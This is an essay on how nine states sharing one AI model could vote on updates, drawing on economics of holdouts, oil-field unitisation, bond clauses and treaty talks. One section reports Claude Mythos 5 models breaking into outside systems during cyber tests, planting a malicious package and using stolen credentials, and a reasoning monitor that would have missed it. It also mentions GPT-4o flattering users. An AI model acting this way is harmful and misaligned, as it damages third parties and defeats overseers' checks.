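In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no negotiating procedure can fully solve this problem, even for two parties. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know what an item is worth to themselves but not to the other. The two values are independent, and neither party can be sure that a sale would benefit them overall. Either may walk away, and nobody else puts in money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Both sides gain by misstating what the item is worth to them, and the deal doesn't generate enough money to reward them both for honesty.

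For a shared AI, the eight members are the buyer and the ninth member's consent is the item for sale. Suppose the eight's combined gain and the ninth's loss could each be anything from 0 to 20 units, with all values equally likely. The best possible procedure completes the deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 5. It blocks about 44% of the updates that would help the group, but the blocked updates are the least valuable ones, so the group loses only about 16% of the potential gain.

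Larger groups do much worse. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person's gain or loss is known only to them and independent of the others'. It proves, under very mild conditions, that the chance of the group reaching an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows. In one of its examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer.

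Holdouts are harder to overcome in larger groups. Suppose each member has an even chance of gaining 4 units from an update or losing 1. A member that gains 4 can pretend to lose 1 and ask for compensation. In a large group, its answer hardly affects whether the update passes, so it has little reason to be honest and give up the compensation. With nine members, the update benefits the group as a whole 98% of the time, but no voluntary procedure without outside money can pass it more than 62% of the time. With 100 members, the update almost always benefits the group, but no such procedure can pass it more than about 6% of the time.

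Nine states are therefore few enough to reach many good agreements, if they can find a procedure close to the best one. A shared AI that gave every new member a veto would gradually lose the advantage of having few members.

Both theorems assume that members can refuse after they learn what an update is worth to them. Economists have designed payment schemes that reward honest answers without outside money, but these schemes leave some participants worse off in some cases, and a member that expected this would withdraw. The nine could commit to such a scheme when they found the project, before they know which updates will hurt them. The theorems also assume that members' values are independent. If updates tend to help or hurt similar members alike, checking their answers against one another makes lying harder.

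### Land purchases in the laboratory

A developer who needs several adjoining plots has the same difficulty, because any owner can stop the project. In laboratory experiments, researchers set each plot's value to its owner, so they can see who is refusing a good offer.

Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, found that holding out was common under all the bargaining rules they tried and paid on average. When they allowed several rounds, both sides opened more aggressively, but nearly all the deals eventually closed. Groups with several rounds captured more of the available gains than groups with one, even when delay was costly. In Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2011), *The holdout problem and urban sprawl*, buyers dealt with one to four owners and earned less when there were more owners. Charging for delay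 made owners hold out less but left both buyers and owners with less money.

A government can end a holdout through compulsory purchase, which forces the owner to sell at an official price. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2017) tested whether this helps. Participants lost 18.8% of their maximum possible joint earnings without compulsory purchase and 19.4% with it.

Much of the first loss came from buyers who offered too little. In the experiment, a buyer needed two plots and could make up to five rounds of offers, and everyone lost 5% of their earnings each time a round failed. The following figures are from Winn and McCarter's 2016 draft of *Who's Holding Out?*, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones. Owners refused an offer above their own value in 22.6% of cases, while 60% of buyers' final offers were lower than was in the buyers' own interest. Nine worthwhile deals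 failed, and in four of them no owner was holding out. Proposers in Ali's games with language models lost deals in much the same way.

Compulsory purchase removed most of the delay, but buyers and owners spent heavily contesting the official price, and some owners had to sell land that was worth more to them than to the buyer.

Competition worked better than compulsion. Winn and McCarter report that when buyers could turn to a substitute plot worth 20% less to them, the loss fell to 10.1% of the surplus. The share of owners who refused a profitable offer also fell, to 6.7% in the draft paper. For a shared AI, a spare vote serves the same purpose as the substitute plot. An alternative version of the update could too, if it avoids the part that needs the objector's help.

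Holding out can be a bigger obstacle than these results suggest. In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018), a buyer needed four plots, and 48.3% of owners refused an offer above the value of their plot. Only half of the worthwhile deals closed. This experiment had more owners than the earlier one, they could talk to one another, and delay cost them nothing, so it is hard to know which difference mattered most. Nine governments could also talk privately, and some could probably wait without much loss.

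DeSantis and colleagues then tested two taxes designed to discourage false claims. Under the first, an owner who refused an offer had to pay property tax on the amount offered. About as many owners held out as before, but for roughly half as much money, and 79% of worthwhile deals closed. Under the second, owners named their own price, paid tax on it, and had to sell if a computerised buyer could afford all four plots. 94.2% of owners named a price above their true value, although in theory they should have named the true value. Their prices were still low enough for 83% of worthwhile deals to close.

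The members of a shared AI could adapt the first tax by raising the annual dues of any member that turns down compensation, on the grounds that this member must value the current version at least as much as the compensation offered. The charge would make bluffing more expensive, but a member with a real objection would also have to pay it.

### Oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and Wyoming

Several companies often hold drilling rights above the same oil reservoir. Oil flows towards whoever pumps it, so each company hurries to drill first. This rush lowers the pressure in the reservoir, which leaves much of the oil trapped. If the companies appoint one operator and share the revenue, they can recover far more oil with fewer wells. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, compared how often companies managed this under three sets of rules.

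| | Consent required | Output from jointly operated fields, 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | All companies | 0% | 20% |
| Oklahoma | 63%, weighted by acreage (85% before 1951) | 9% | 38% |
| Wyoming, mostly federal land | A majority, usually before drilling | 58% | 82% |

The Oklahoma rule seems to have helped. After adjusting for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that Oklahoma's policies added 14 percentage points in 1975 and an average of 37 since 1948. The gap between these estimates leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The states also differed in other ways. Texas antitrust law had effectively prohibited joint operation until 1949, and small oil firms had more political influence there.

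In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 134 went ahead without everyone's agreement. Everyone signed in the other 127, perhaps partly because a company gained little by refusing when the rest could proceed without it.

In Texas, companies often responded to a refusal by dividing a field into several separate operations. The Slaughter field ended up with 28 of them. To stop oil crossing the boundaries, companies drilled 427 extra wells, at a total cost of $156 million. A shared AI could split similarly if members who can't agree on an update begin running separate versions. Each group would then have to pay for its own testing and security.

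Wyoming did best largely because companies there agreed earlier. Before drilling, nobody knows whose land holds the most oil, so sharing revenue by acreage looks fair to everyone. After drilling, each company has private information about its own part of the field and a reason to dispute the shares. On older federal fields where drilling had already begun, negotiations were slow or failed, much as in Texas. Timing may have mattered more than the number of companies that had to consent.

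Many disputes in Texas involved sincere disagreement as well as tactics. On the Prentice field, companies' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Small firms also resisted because state regulators let them drill more wells per acre than large firms, and they would join only if they kept this advantage. A member of a shared AI might similarly refuse a safety fix unless the group let it keep an existing privilege, such as priority access to computing time.

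The nine members could follow Wyoming's example by agreeing on compensation rules at the start. For instance, any member whose approved uses perform measurably worse after an update could receive extra computing time under a fixed formula. Such rules would be much easier to negotiate before anyone knew whose uses would suffer.

### Government bonds and collective action clauses

A government that can't repay its debts may ask bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth less. A holder that refuses doesn't usually stop the exchange but can sue for full payment while others accept a loss. Collective action clauses allow a large majority of bondholders, often two thirds or three quarters, to impose the exchange on the rest. According to New Rules for Global Finance's *Contractual Approach*, about 30% of emerging-market government bonds had such clauses at the end of 2002, and nearly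 all new international issues had them by early 2005.

*Restructuring sovereign bonds* (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, 2020) covers 418 bonds in 23 restructurings. In Argentina's 2005 exchange, holders of about 20% of the debt refused to take part, and years of litigation followed. Across the sample, the final share of holdouts was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for bonds with collective action clauses than for otherwise similar bonds without them.

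In Greece's 2012 restructuring, holders of 60% of the bonds issued under foreign law refused the exchange at first, and collective action clauses reduced this to 29%. The clauses required a separate vote on each bond issue, and more than half of the foreign-law issues that had them missed the threshold. Investors had bought enough of some issues to block them. Blocking a $500 million issue takes a quarter of it, or $125 million, while blocking a $5 billion issue takes $1.25 billion. About €6.4 billion stayed out of the exchange, and Greece later repaid it in full.

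For bonds governed by Greek law, however, the Greek parliament added clauses that pooled votes across government bond issues, so that two thirds of the total vote could bind every bondholder. Participation in those issues rose from 82.5% to 100%. Fang and colleagues simulated different clauses for the Argentine, Uruguayan and Greek restructurings and found that only a single pooled vote would have secured full participation.

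If a shared AI's rules required approval from each of several groups of members, such as chip producers and countries that supply data, anyone who wanted to block an update could concentrate on the smallest group. The founders' test in Forethought's plan has the same weakness.

The comparison with bonds has limits because bondholders mostly want money and a court can enforce a vote against them. Perhaps neither is true of a state that loses a vote on an AI's behaviour.

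### Holdout or sincere objector?

Fang and colleagues found that when losses were 25 percentage points larger, the share of holders who refused was 9 points higher. Specialist investors may have seen more profit in suing, or ordinary savers may have found the terms intolerable, and the participation figures can't show which. A no vote on an update to a shared AI is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a holdout or from a sincere objector (a member that the update would leave worse off).

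In experiments, the researchers know each person's true value, so Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, in *A Behavioral Model of Multilateral Bargaining and Holdout*, could model two types, strategic players and sincere ones who reject anything below a fixed minimum. Real members may be both strategic and sincere. A Texas company might have gained from joint operation at any plausible share and still honestly believed the others were undervaluing its oil. Some refusals are probably mistakes. In Winn and McCarter's draft, a few owners turned down offers far above their value, apparently out of confusion, even though the buyer could force a sale or go elsewhere.

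A member's willingness to take money is poor evidence of its motives. A member that would really lose 10 units from an update should accept 12 in compensation, but so would a holdout. The other members can learn more by offering to repair the harm. If a member objects that the new weights make more errors in its language, for example, they could offer to fund further training on that language before release. A sincere objector should value this offer, but a holdout has little use for it and will probably ask for something else.

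This test doesn't work for every objection. More training won't satisfy a government that thinks a new alignment target is wrong in principle. A member might also claim that an update would weaken a classified defence system, and refuse to show the others evidence. Testers with security clearance could run both versions on that system and report only whether performance had fallen. The members would need to have agreed on the testers before the dispute began.

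The AI's governors will sometimes misjudge whether a member is holding out for payment or sincerely objecting. If they pay a holdout, other members learn that refusing is profitable. Dismissing a sincere objector may impose a serious loss on that member and cause the governors to miss a fault that affects others too. A seven-of-nine rule avoids judging motives, but it overrides sincere objectors along with holdouts.

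For safety fixes, it seems best to let seven votes pass the update and to compensate any outvoted member that can later show a loss. A holdout then can't delay the fix, and it should have no loss to show because it gains from the update. The risk is that the parties spend heavily on arguing over the amount. In Winn and McCarter's draft, spending on the contest over the official price used up 13.7% of the available surplus, nearly as much as delay used up when owners were free to refuse. A fixed compensation formula and a limit on what each side may spend would reduce this spending.

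Payment after the fact is much less suitable for changes to the alignment target, because the losses may be slow to appear or impossible to compensate. A higher threshold is easier to justify for these changes, even though it gives holdouts more power.

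## Would a shared AI freeze in an outdated or unsafe version?

Even if nobody holds out for payment, nine members can fail to pass a good update because some of them misjudge it. Suppose each member independently approves a good update with probability 0.9. Under unanimity, the update passes only if all nine approve, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. Under a seven-of-nine rule, it also passes if exactly eight members approve (another 39%) or exactly seven do (17%), for a total of 95%.

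| Members who must agree | Good update passes | Harmful update passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 38.7% | 0.002% |

If the group votes on 1,000 good updates and 1,000 harmful ones, raising the threshold from five votes to seven blocks about 95 more harmful updates and 52 more good ones. Raising it from seven to nine blocks only four more harmful updates but 560 more good ones. That second increase is worthwhile only if the damage from a harmful update is about 130 times the benefit of a good one. A hostile rewrite of the alignment target might be that damaging, but few routine updates could be.

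The result is sensitive to how reliable the members are. Under a unanimity rule, 90% of good updates would pass only if each member approved them 98.8% of the time.

### Shared evidence, blocs and second attempts

Members won't judge updates independently if they all read the same test report. Suppose that half the time all nine follow the report and vote alike, and otherwise they vote as before. A good update now passes 64% of the time under unanimity, much more often than before, and 92% under seven of nine. But a harmful update passes 15% of the time under either rule, because all nine members sometimes follow a misleading report. A high threshold does very little to stop mistakes that all members share, so it protects the group mainly when their mistakes differ.

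Alliances can also make a seven-of-nine rule work exactly like unanimity. If the nine vote as three blocs of three, two blocs have only six votes, so every bloc has a veto, even if the group chose seven of nine to avoid vetoes. Both rules then pass 73% of good updates and 2.7% of harmful ones, while a simple majority passes 97% and 22%.

Unanimity blocks the most good updates when members' objections never overlap, as when each update inconveniences a different member. If each of nine members objects to a different 10% of good updates, 90% of good updates have exactly one objector. A unanimity rule then passes only 10% of good updates, while an eight-of-nine rule passes all of them.

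Members can vote again on a failed update. If they judged it afresh each time, a good update would have a 77% chance of passing within three attempts under unanimity. With one vote every three months, it would pass nearly five months late on average. A harmful update would have a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts under simple majority, 4% under seven of nine and 0.02% under unanimity. Repeated voting therefore favours a high threshold, provided that members who object to good updates can change their minds. If their objections come from lasting interests, voting again doesn't help, and 61% of good updates never pass under unanimity.

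### Why members may prefer the version already in force

The votes against good updates discussed so far were errors of judgement. A member can also vote against a good update for sound reasons of its own and leave the group worse off.

A member may oppose a change because it doesn't know whether it will win or lose. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example. Scaled to 100 people, 60 would gain 0.2 units each from a reform and 40 would lose 0.2 each. If everyone knew their own fate, the reform would pass by majority vote. But only 40 people know that they will gain. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects to lose 0.067 units, and all 60 vote no.

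Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass, if people who will lose think they might win. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that once such a reform is in force, the losers discover who they are and can vote to repeal it, whereas nobody learns who would gain or lose from a reform that is never adopted. They think this may explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey showed little enthusiasm for freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, and then became its firmest defenders.

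Better information makes a freeze less likely in Fernandez and Rodrik's example, which uses majority voting, but under unanimity it can make a freeze more likely. Suppose an update will gain eight members 2 units each and the ninth will lose 4, but nobody knows which member will be the ninth. Each expects to gain about 1.3 units, so all nine vote yes. When the loser finds out, it can't get the update repealed, because any of the other eight can veto the repeal. Testing the new weights on each member's own tasks before the vote would prevent this, but the member that stood to lose would then have a reason to veto an update worth 12 units to the group, unless the winners compensated it.

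Members may also refuse a change they want today because they might not be able to undo it later. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) study groups whose preferences shift over time and whose latest decision stays in force until they agree on another. In an example from their 2011 draft, all parties want more public spending during a recession, but fiscal conservatives vote against it because they fear their opponents will veto cuts when the economy recovers.

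A shared AI could have the same problem during a wave of cyberattacks. Suppose a strict limit on answering security questions would be worth 3 units to every member this year. After that, a member with a large software industry would lose 1 unit a year from the limit, while another member would still want it. If removing the limit takes all nine votes, the first member can expect the other to block its removal. The first member should then vote against the limit today if it thinks the limit will last more than three years after the attacks, even though every member wants the limit now.

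Dziuda and Loeper prove that this can produce complete gridlock between members whose preferences are almost the same, provided they care enough about the future. In the 2011 draft, they add that requiring more consents makes agreement harder in two ways. More members have to agree, and because the next agreement is then less likely, each member defends its favourite status quo more stubbornly. Under simple majority the distortion disappears in their model, since one player's vote always decides and that player can reverse any change later. The model leaves out side payments, which might make some of the lost agreements possible. Giving temporary measures an expiry date would also help.

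The remaining source of bias is that groups try new policies too rarely. A group often learns how a policy suits each member only by using it, and Strulovici (2010) shows in *Learning While Voting* that groups experiment less than they should. Members fear what he calls the "loser trap", in which the policy turns out badly for them but enough others benefit to keep it, and "winner frustration", in which it turns out well for them but the others abandon it.

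An example with invented numbers shows how the voting rule matters. Suppose nine members share an AI, and the old version is worth 1 unit a year to each of them. A new version would be worth 1.5 units a year to each member it suits and nothing to the rest. Each member has an even chance of being suited, and a free trial would reveal who is. After the trial, the new version stays only if enough members vote to keep it.

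- **Simple majority.** Five suited members would keep the new version, although the group would then get 7.5 units a year instead of 9. Allowing for this, each member expects 0.98 units if there is a trial and 1 if there isn't, so they turn down a free chance to learn.
- **Seven of nine.** The new version stays only if it suits at least seven members, which is also when the group gains from it. Each member expects 1.02 units, so they hold the trial.
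- **Unanimity.** The trial is safe for everyone, but the new version stays only if it suits all nine, which happens once in 512 trials.

Unanimity therefore encourages a group to try new versions but leads it to reject nearly all of them. This holds only if the old version returns automatically after the trial. If the new version stays in place until all nine members vote to remove it, one member whom it suits can force it on the other eight. Each member would then expect only about 0.75 units, and nobody would agree to the trial.

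Strulovici proves in a 2009 version of the paper that no fixed threshold is best in all cases, and finds that one that rises on a schedule can do better. For example, the members might require four votes to start a trial, five to continue it after three months and seven after six, because more members should support a version worth keeping by then. *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules* adds that a group without vetoes can experiment as much as it should even if members can transfer only tiny amounts, while a group with vetoes needs larger transfers.

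### Tightening a limit and loosening it

The danger of a freeze depends on what the group has frozen. Suppose the nine members disagree about how long to test each new version before using it. One wants 10 days, another 20, and so on up to 90, and each prefers any period closer to their own choice. Under unanimity, the group can't change any period from 10 to 90 days, because at least one member always prefers the current one. If seven of the nine must agree, only periods from 30 to 70 days can't be changed. Under simple majority, the group would replace any other period with 50 days.

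If the founders start with a 10-day testing period, unanimity keeps it there even though eight members want a longer one. The boldest member then sets the level of caution, as Aarne and Petrie warned. If the founders start with 90 days, the most cautious member sets it, and the other eight wait longer than they think necessary for every improvement.

The members could set different thresholds for lengthening and shortening the testing period. If lengthening it takes five votes and shortening it takes eight, any period from 50 to 80 days can get stuck. A group that began at 10 days would move up to 50. This fits the earlier calculation that it may be better to require fewer votes to add a limit than to remove one.

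However, Dziuda and Loeper warn that lopsided rules can backfire. They cite the United States Congress, where proposals that increase spending or reduce revenue need 60% of the votes but proposals that cut the deficit need only a simple majority. The rule should reduce deficits, but legislators who expect trouble restoring a spending programme may fight harder against cutting it. In the testing example, the member that wants 50 days casts the fifth vote for moving from 40 to 50. If it suspects it may prefer 40 again next year, it has a reason to vote no, because going back would take eight votes.

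*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more extreme arrangement, a "ratchet" that allows the rules on AI chips to become looser but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie think it might make sense after a major accident, when governments agree that advanced AI is dangerous but not on how dangerous it is. The chips would at first refuse all computations above a moderate size, and governments would then add exceptions for types of work they considered safe. Users would not have to fear that a later update would impose abusive rules.

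A ratchet makes the starting version critical, and even a strict one may not stay safe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that if the original rules had a security flaw, nobody could force users to install a patch. Better algorithms could also make computations below the size limit dangerous, which is also a risk under the draft superintelligence treaty.

### American import duties and the Polish veto

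Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, all thirteen states had to approve an amendment, and Congress had no power to tax. In 1781 Congress asked the states to let it charge a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island, which depended on trade, refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty that would last only 25 years. By 1786 New York was the only state blocking the duty, and it would agree only on terms that Congress rejected. Congress could not tax imports until the constitution drafted in 1787 replaced the Articles.

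Unanimity is harder to reach with thirteen members than with nine. If each of thirteen states approves with probability 0.9, all of them will approve only 25% of the time. Persistence may not succeed either, because a proposer can lose old votes while it collects new ones, as Virginia's reversal shows. New York was probably more of a sincere objector than a holdout, since it raised much of its revenue from duties at its own port and stood to lose by sharing them. Compensation might have won it over, but Congress was asking for the tax because it had no money.

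Deputies in the Sejm, the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, had a stronger veto, the *liberum veto*. From 1652, one deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Under Augustus III, who reigned for thirty years until 1763, only one Sejm completed its business. Russia and Prussia paid deputies to use the veto and worked to preserve it. Between 1772 and 1795, they and Austria divided the whole country among themselves, and the veto became a standard explanation for the country's collapse.

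Some historians doubt that the veto deserves so much of the blame. The Sejm had sought unanimity for generations before 1652 without paralysis. A deputy who broke up a session was often acting for a great noble family or a foreign court, and these patrons might have found other ways to obstruct the Sejm. The nobles could also get around the veto by forming a confederation, a league whose Sejm decided by majority. Reformers abolished the veto through such a Sejm in 1791. But Russia's allies had used the same device in 1773 so that no single deputy could stop the Sejm from ratifying the first partition of Poland.

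The Polish record therefore suggests that a veto is most dangerous when outsiders can buy it, which is a narrower warning than the usual one. A rival of the nine members might find it cheaper to influence one government than to build a better AI. A Polish veto also cancelled a whole session's work, and a veto on a new AI version could similarly block many changes at once, because developers usually release them together. If each of ten changes has an independent 5% chance of provoking a veto, the combined version has about a 60% chance of passing. Voting on changes separately would help where engineers can separate them.

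### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and they have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, stopped the states from opening negotiations on a binding treaty at their review conference in November 2026.

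The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to Jurist that number includes states that are only open to negotiating. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77% of its members, enough to pass a proposal under a three-quarters rule. Support looked broader when states voted instead of seeking consensus. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution three weeks earlier.

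The conference did reach agreement, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the final days. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. Overnight from Friday to Saturday, the protocol became an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, under the draft, states would still negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the prohibitions had been removed and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

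States will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and only then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". Løvold, who favours binding rules, thinks it only gives Russia and the United States another chance to veto later.

This veto blocked tighter rules, so the states most comfortable with autonomous weapons determined how far the agreement could go. The technology was also advancing. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the convention's expert group, warned in March that "we will be overtaken by technological developments", in a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint. The objectors hold that existing laws of war already cover these weapons, but a group that needs consensus can give way to them without establishing whether they are right.

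Unanimity may therefore be more likely to produce a series of weak updates to a shared AI than to freeze it. Eight members that want to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks might have to exempt government users, then contractors, and finally settle for a warning message. Counting the updates such a group passed would overstate its progress.

A majority vote would have helped the weapons talks less than it would help a shared AI. States can decline to join a treaty, so 98 of them could have written one that the countries most likely to build the weapons didn't join. An update to shared weights changes the model for every member, which makes a lower threshold more effective but also riskier for members who are outvoted.

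Famous failures are a biased sample, because organisations that reach consensus quietly attract little attention. A survey of people who work at international organisations provides broader but more subjective evidence. According to Forethought's summary, respondents thought their organisations solved problems less well when decisions needed consensus. The same review lists high compliance as an advantage of unanimity. States may more faithfully carry out the few decisions they have all approved, but this matters less when engineers can install an update for everyone.

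### How often a deployed AI needs correcting

The harm a freeze would do depends partly on how often AI models need correction after their developers have tested them. Evidence that this is not rare comes from an assessment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which the company's models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

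Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, also missed an incident from January 2026 that came to light only in August. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. A member of a shared AI could have voted in good faith against retraining in July and for it in September.

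These figures don't show how often released models prove faulty. Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incident of similar severity, but most of those transcripts did not come from ordinary customers. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in normal use. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) refers to a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. The evidence does suggest that serious faults can get past careful testing and stay hidden for months, so the founders of a shared AI should expect to correct it.

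A shared AI will probably need correcting more than once. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. If fixing a fault takes three successive updates and each member approves each update with probability 0.9, all three pass at the first attempt 85% of the time when seven of nine members must approve, but only 6% of the time when all nine must.

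A group that can't agree on new weights could still improve the safeguards around the old ones. The models in the four incidents ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Among these safeguards are filters that detect cyberattacks, which the company found would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Updating a filter is quicker than retraining a model, and the nine members might require only five votes for it. But filters can fail for the same reason as the model. One monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it concluded from that reasoning that the target was simulated.

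Some corrections are needed within days. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, less than a week after releasing it, because the update had made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI could make that decision alone, whereas nine governments that had to agree unanimously might not even have met in that time.

Users may oppose a correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Some had come to treat it as a friend. People protested again when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although by the company's count only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

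A government in the group could face the same protests from its citizens, and under unanimity its veto would keep the old version running in all nine countries. The objection might be sincere, since people can lose something they value even when a new model does better on every test. The members could let those users keep the old version for a while if the update only changes the model's manner, but this would be unsafe if the update repairs a dangerous fault, because attackers would ask for the old version too.

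## What runs when no update is agreed

An unsafe old version is dangerous mainly because it keeps running while the members argue. The founders can avoid this because they choose the default that applies when no update passes. They could let the old version continue, stop the whole AI, switch to a restricted version, or let members leave with their own copies. Each choice changes what a veto is worth, even if the voting threshold stays the same.

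### The price of a refusal

In the earlier example, a holdout blocks an update worth 10 units to each of nine members. Suppose the current version is worth 100 units a year to each. The most the other eight will pay for the holdout's vote depends on what runs if no update is agreed.

| Default | Each of the eight gets without agreement | Most the eight would pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| Old version continues | 100 | 80 |
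| Everything stops | 0 | 880 |
| A restricted version runs, worth 60 | 60 | 400 |
| The eight leave with a copy and install the update, at an extra cost of 6 each | 104 | 48 |

If everything stops, the holdout also loses 110 units, so the others may not believe its threat. The threat should be more credible if the holdout has its own model worth 90 units, because it then loses only 20. A default that stops everything therefore favours the members that need the shared AI least.

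Shutting the system down when no update is agreed lets a holdout demand eleven times as much, and it also weakens the veto of a member with a real objection. Suppose the update would cut one member's benefit from 100 units to 30. If the old version continues, that member can refuse and keep its 100. If the system shuts down, refusing leaves it with nothing, so it will probably accept the 30.

### Rules that expire

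Aarne and Petrie consider several defaults for AI chips in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their basic design, every approver must sign new rules, and each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months. Expiry forces chip owners to install the latest rules, but the chips lock if no new set arrives in time.

The approvers could vary the period, perhaps starting with one month so that engineers can correct early mistakes quickly, then lengthening it once the rules have settled. Shorter periods bring changes into force sooner but put a heavier burden on the people who run the chips, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out. They also create more deadlines at which an approver can seek concessions, with twelve a year under one-month rules compared with four under three-month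 rules.

If the design ended there, one approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the current rules. A single approver could still block new rules, but could no longer shut down the chips alone.

The more signatures an extension needs, the closer the default moves from "the old version continues" to "everything stops". If m of n approvers must sign, any n − m + 1 of them can make the rules lapse by refusing. With nine approvers and a majority rule, that takes five. Requiring eight signatures would let any two approvers threaten a shutdown, while requiring only one would keep the old rules in force as long as any approver wanted them.

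With a low number, however, a few members can prolong rules that the rest want to replace. Aarne and Petrie imagine that all the approvers agree on stricter rules after new evidence of a danger, but one then secretly extends the old rules for its own data centres. They suggest that engineers might be able to prevent an approver from signing two conflicting sets of rules, but leave the details to later research.

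With three approvers, such as three large blocs, no number of required signatures avoids both problems. If one signature is enough, any bloc can prolong the old rules by itself. If all three must sign, any bloc can threaten a shutdown. If two must sign, a single bloc can do neither, but two blocs can refuse an extension until the third gives them something, such as access to its technology. Suppose the third bloc would lose 30 units from a lapse and the others 10 each. The pair could demand up to 30 units between them. However, the third bloc needs only one more signature, so it could offer one of the pair a separate deal. The demand would hold only if the two trusted each other. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such pressure if it made a reluctant power share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules.

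The European Union has used rules that expire unless every member government agrees to renew them. After it froze the assets of Russia's central bank in 2022, all 27 governments had to renew the freeze every six months, so any one of them could have ended it by refusing. In December 2025 the EU moved the freeze to an emergency article of its treaty that allows decisions by qualified majority. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, explains that the freeze now continues until a qualified majority amends it. A government that wants to release the money must therefore persuade others to vote with it.

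The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) describes the freeze as "temporary, reversible and under periodic review" but sets no end date. Hungary's Viktor Orbán called the step unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly recorded that it should not become a precedent. Kreilinger warns that opponents might retaliate by vetoing other decisions that still need unanimity. The founders of a shared AI would do better to agree on an extension rule at the start than to look for one during a dispute.

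Members would probably have to apply expiry and extension rules without special chips for some years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical", and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones. But nine members who run a model in data centres they jointly supervise could write these rules into their contracts with the operators.

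### When expiry helps agreement

An expiry date can win over members who want a measure now but fear being stuck with it later. Dziuda and Loeper show in a 2010 draft that, under fairly mild conditions, members' total welfare is higher if each decision lapses automatically and a default fixed in advance returns. For example, if the strict limit on security questions lapsed after a year, the member with a large software industry could safely vote for it during the wave of cyberattacks. The result concerns a return to an ordinary earlier policy, so it doesn't support a shutdown.

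Members may still refuse to include an expiry date. One that wants the limit to be permanent might veto the expiry date and vote for the limit, guessing that the reluctant member is worried enough about the attacks to accept a permanent limit. Dziuda and Loeper therefore expect some measures to have expiry dates and others not to. Founders could avoid the argument by making expiry automatic for emergency measures before anyone knows which emergency will come first.

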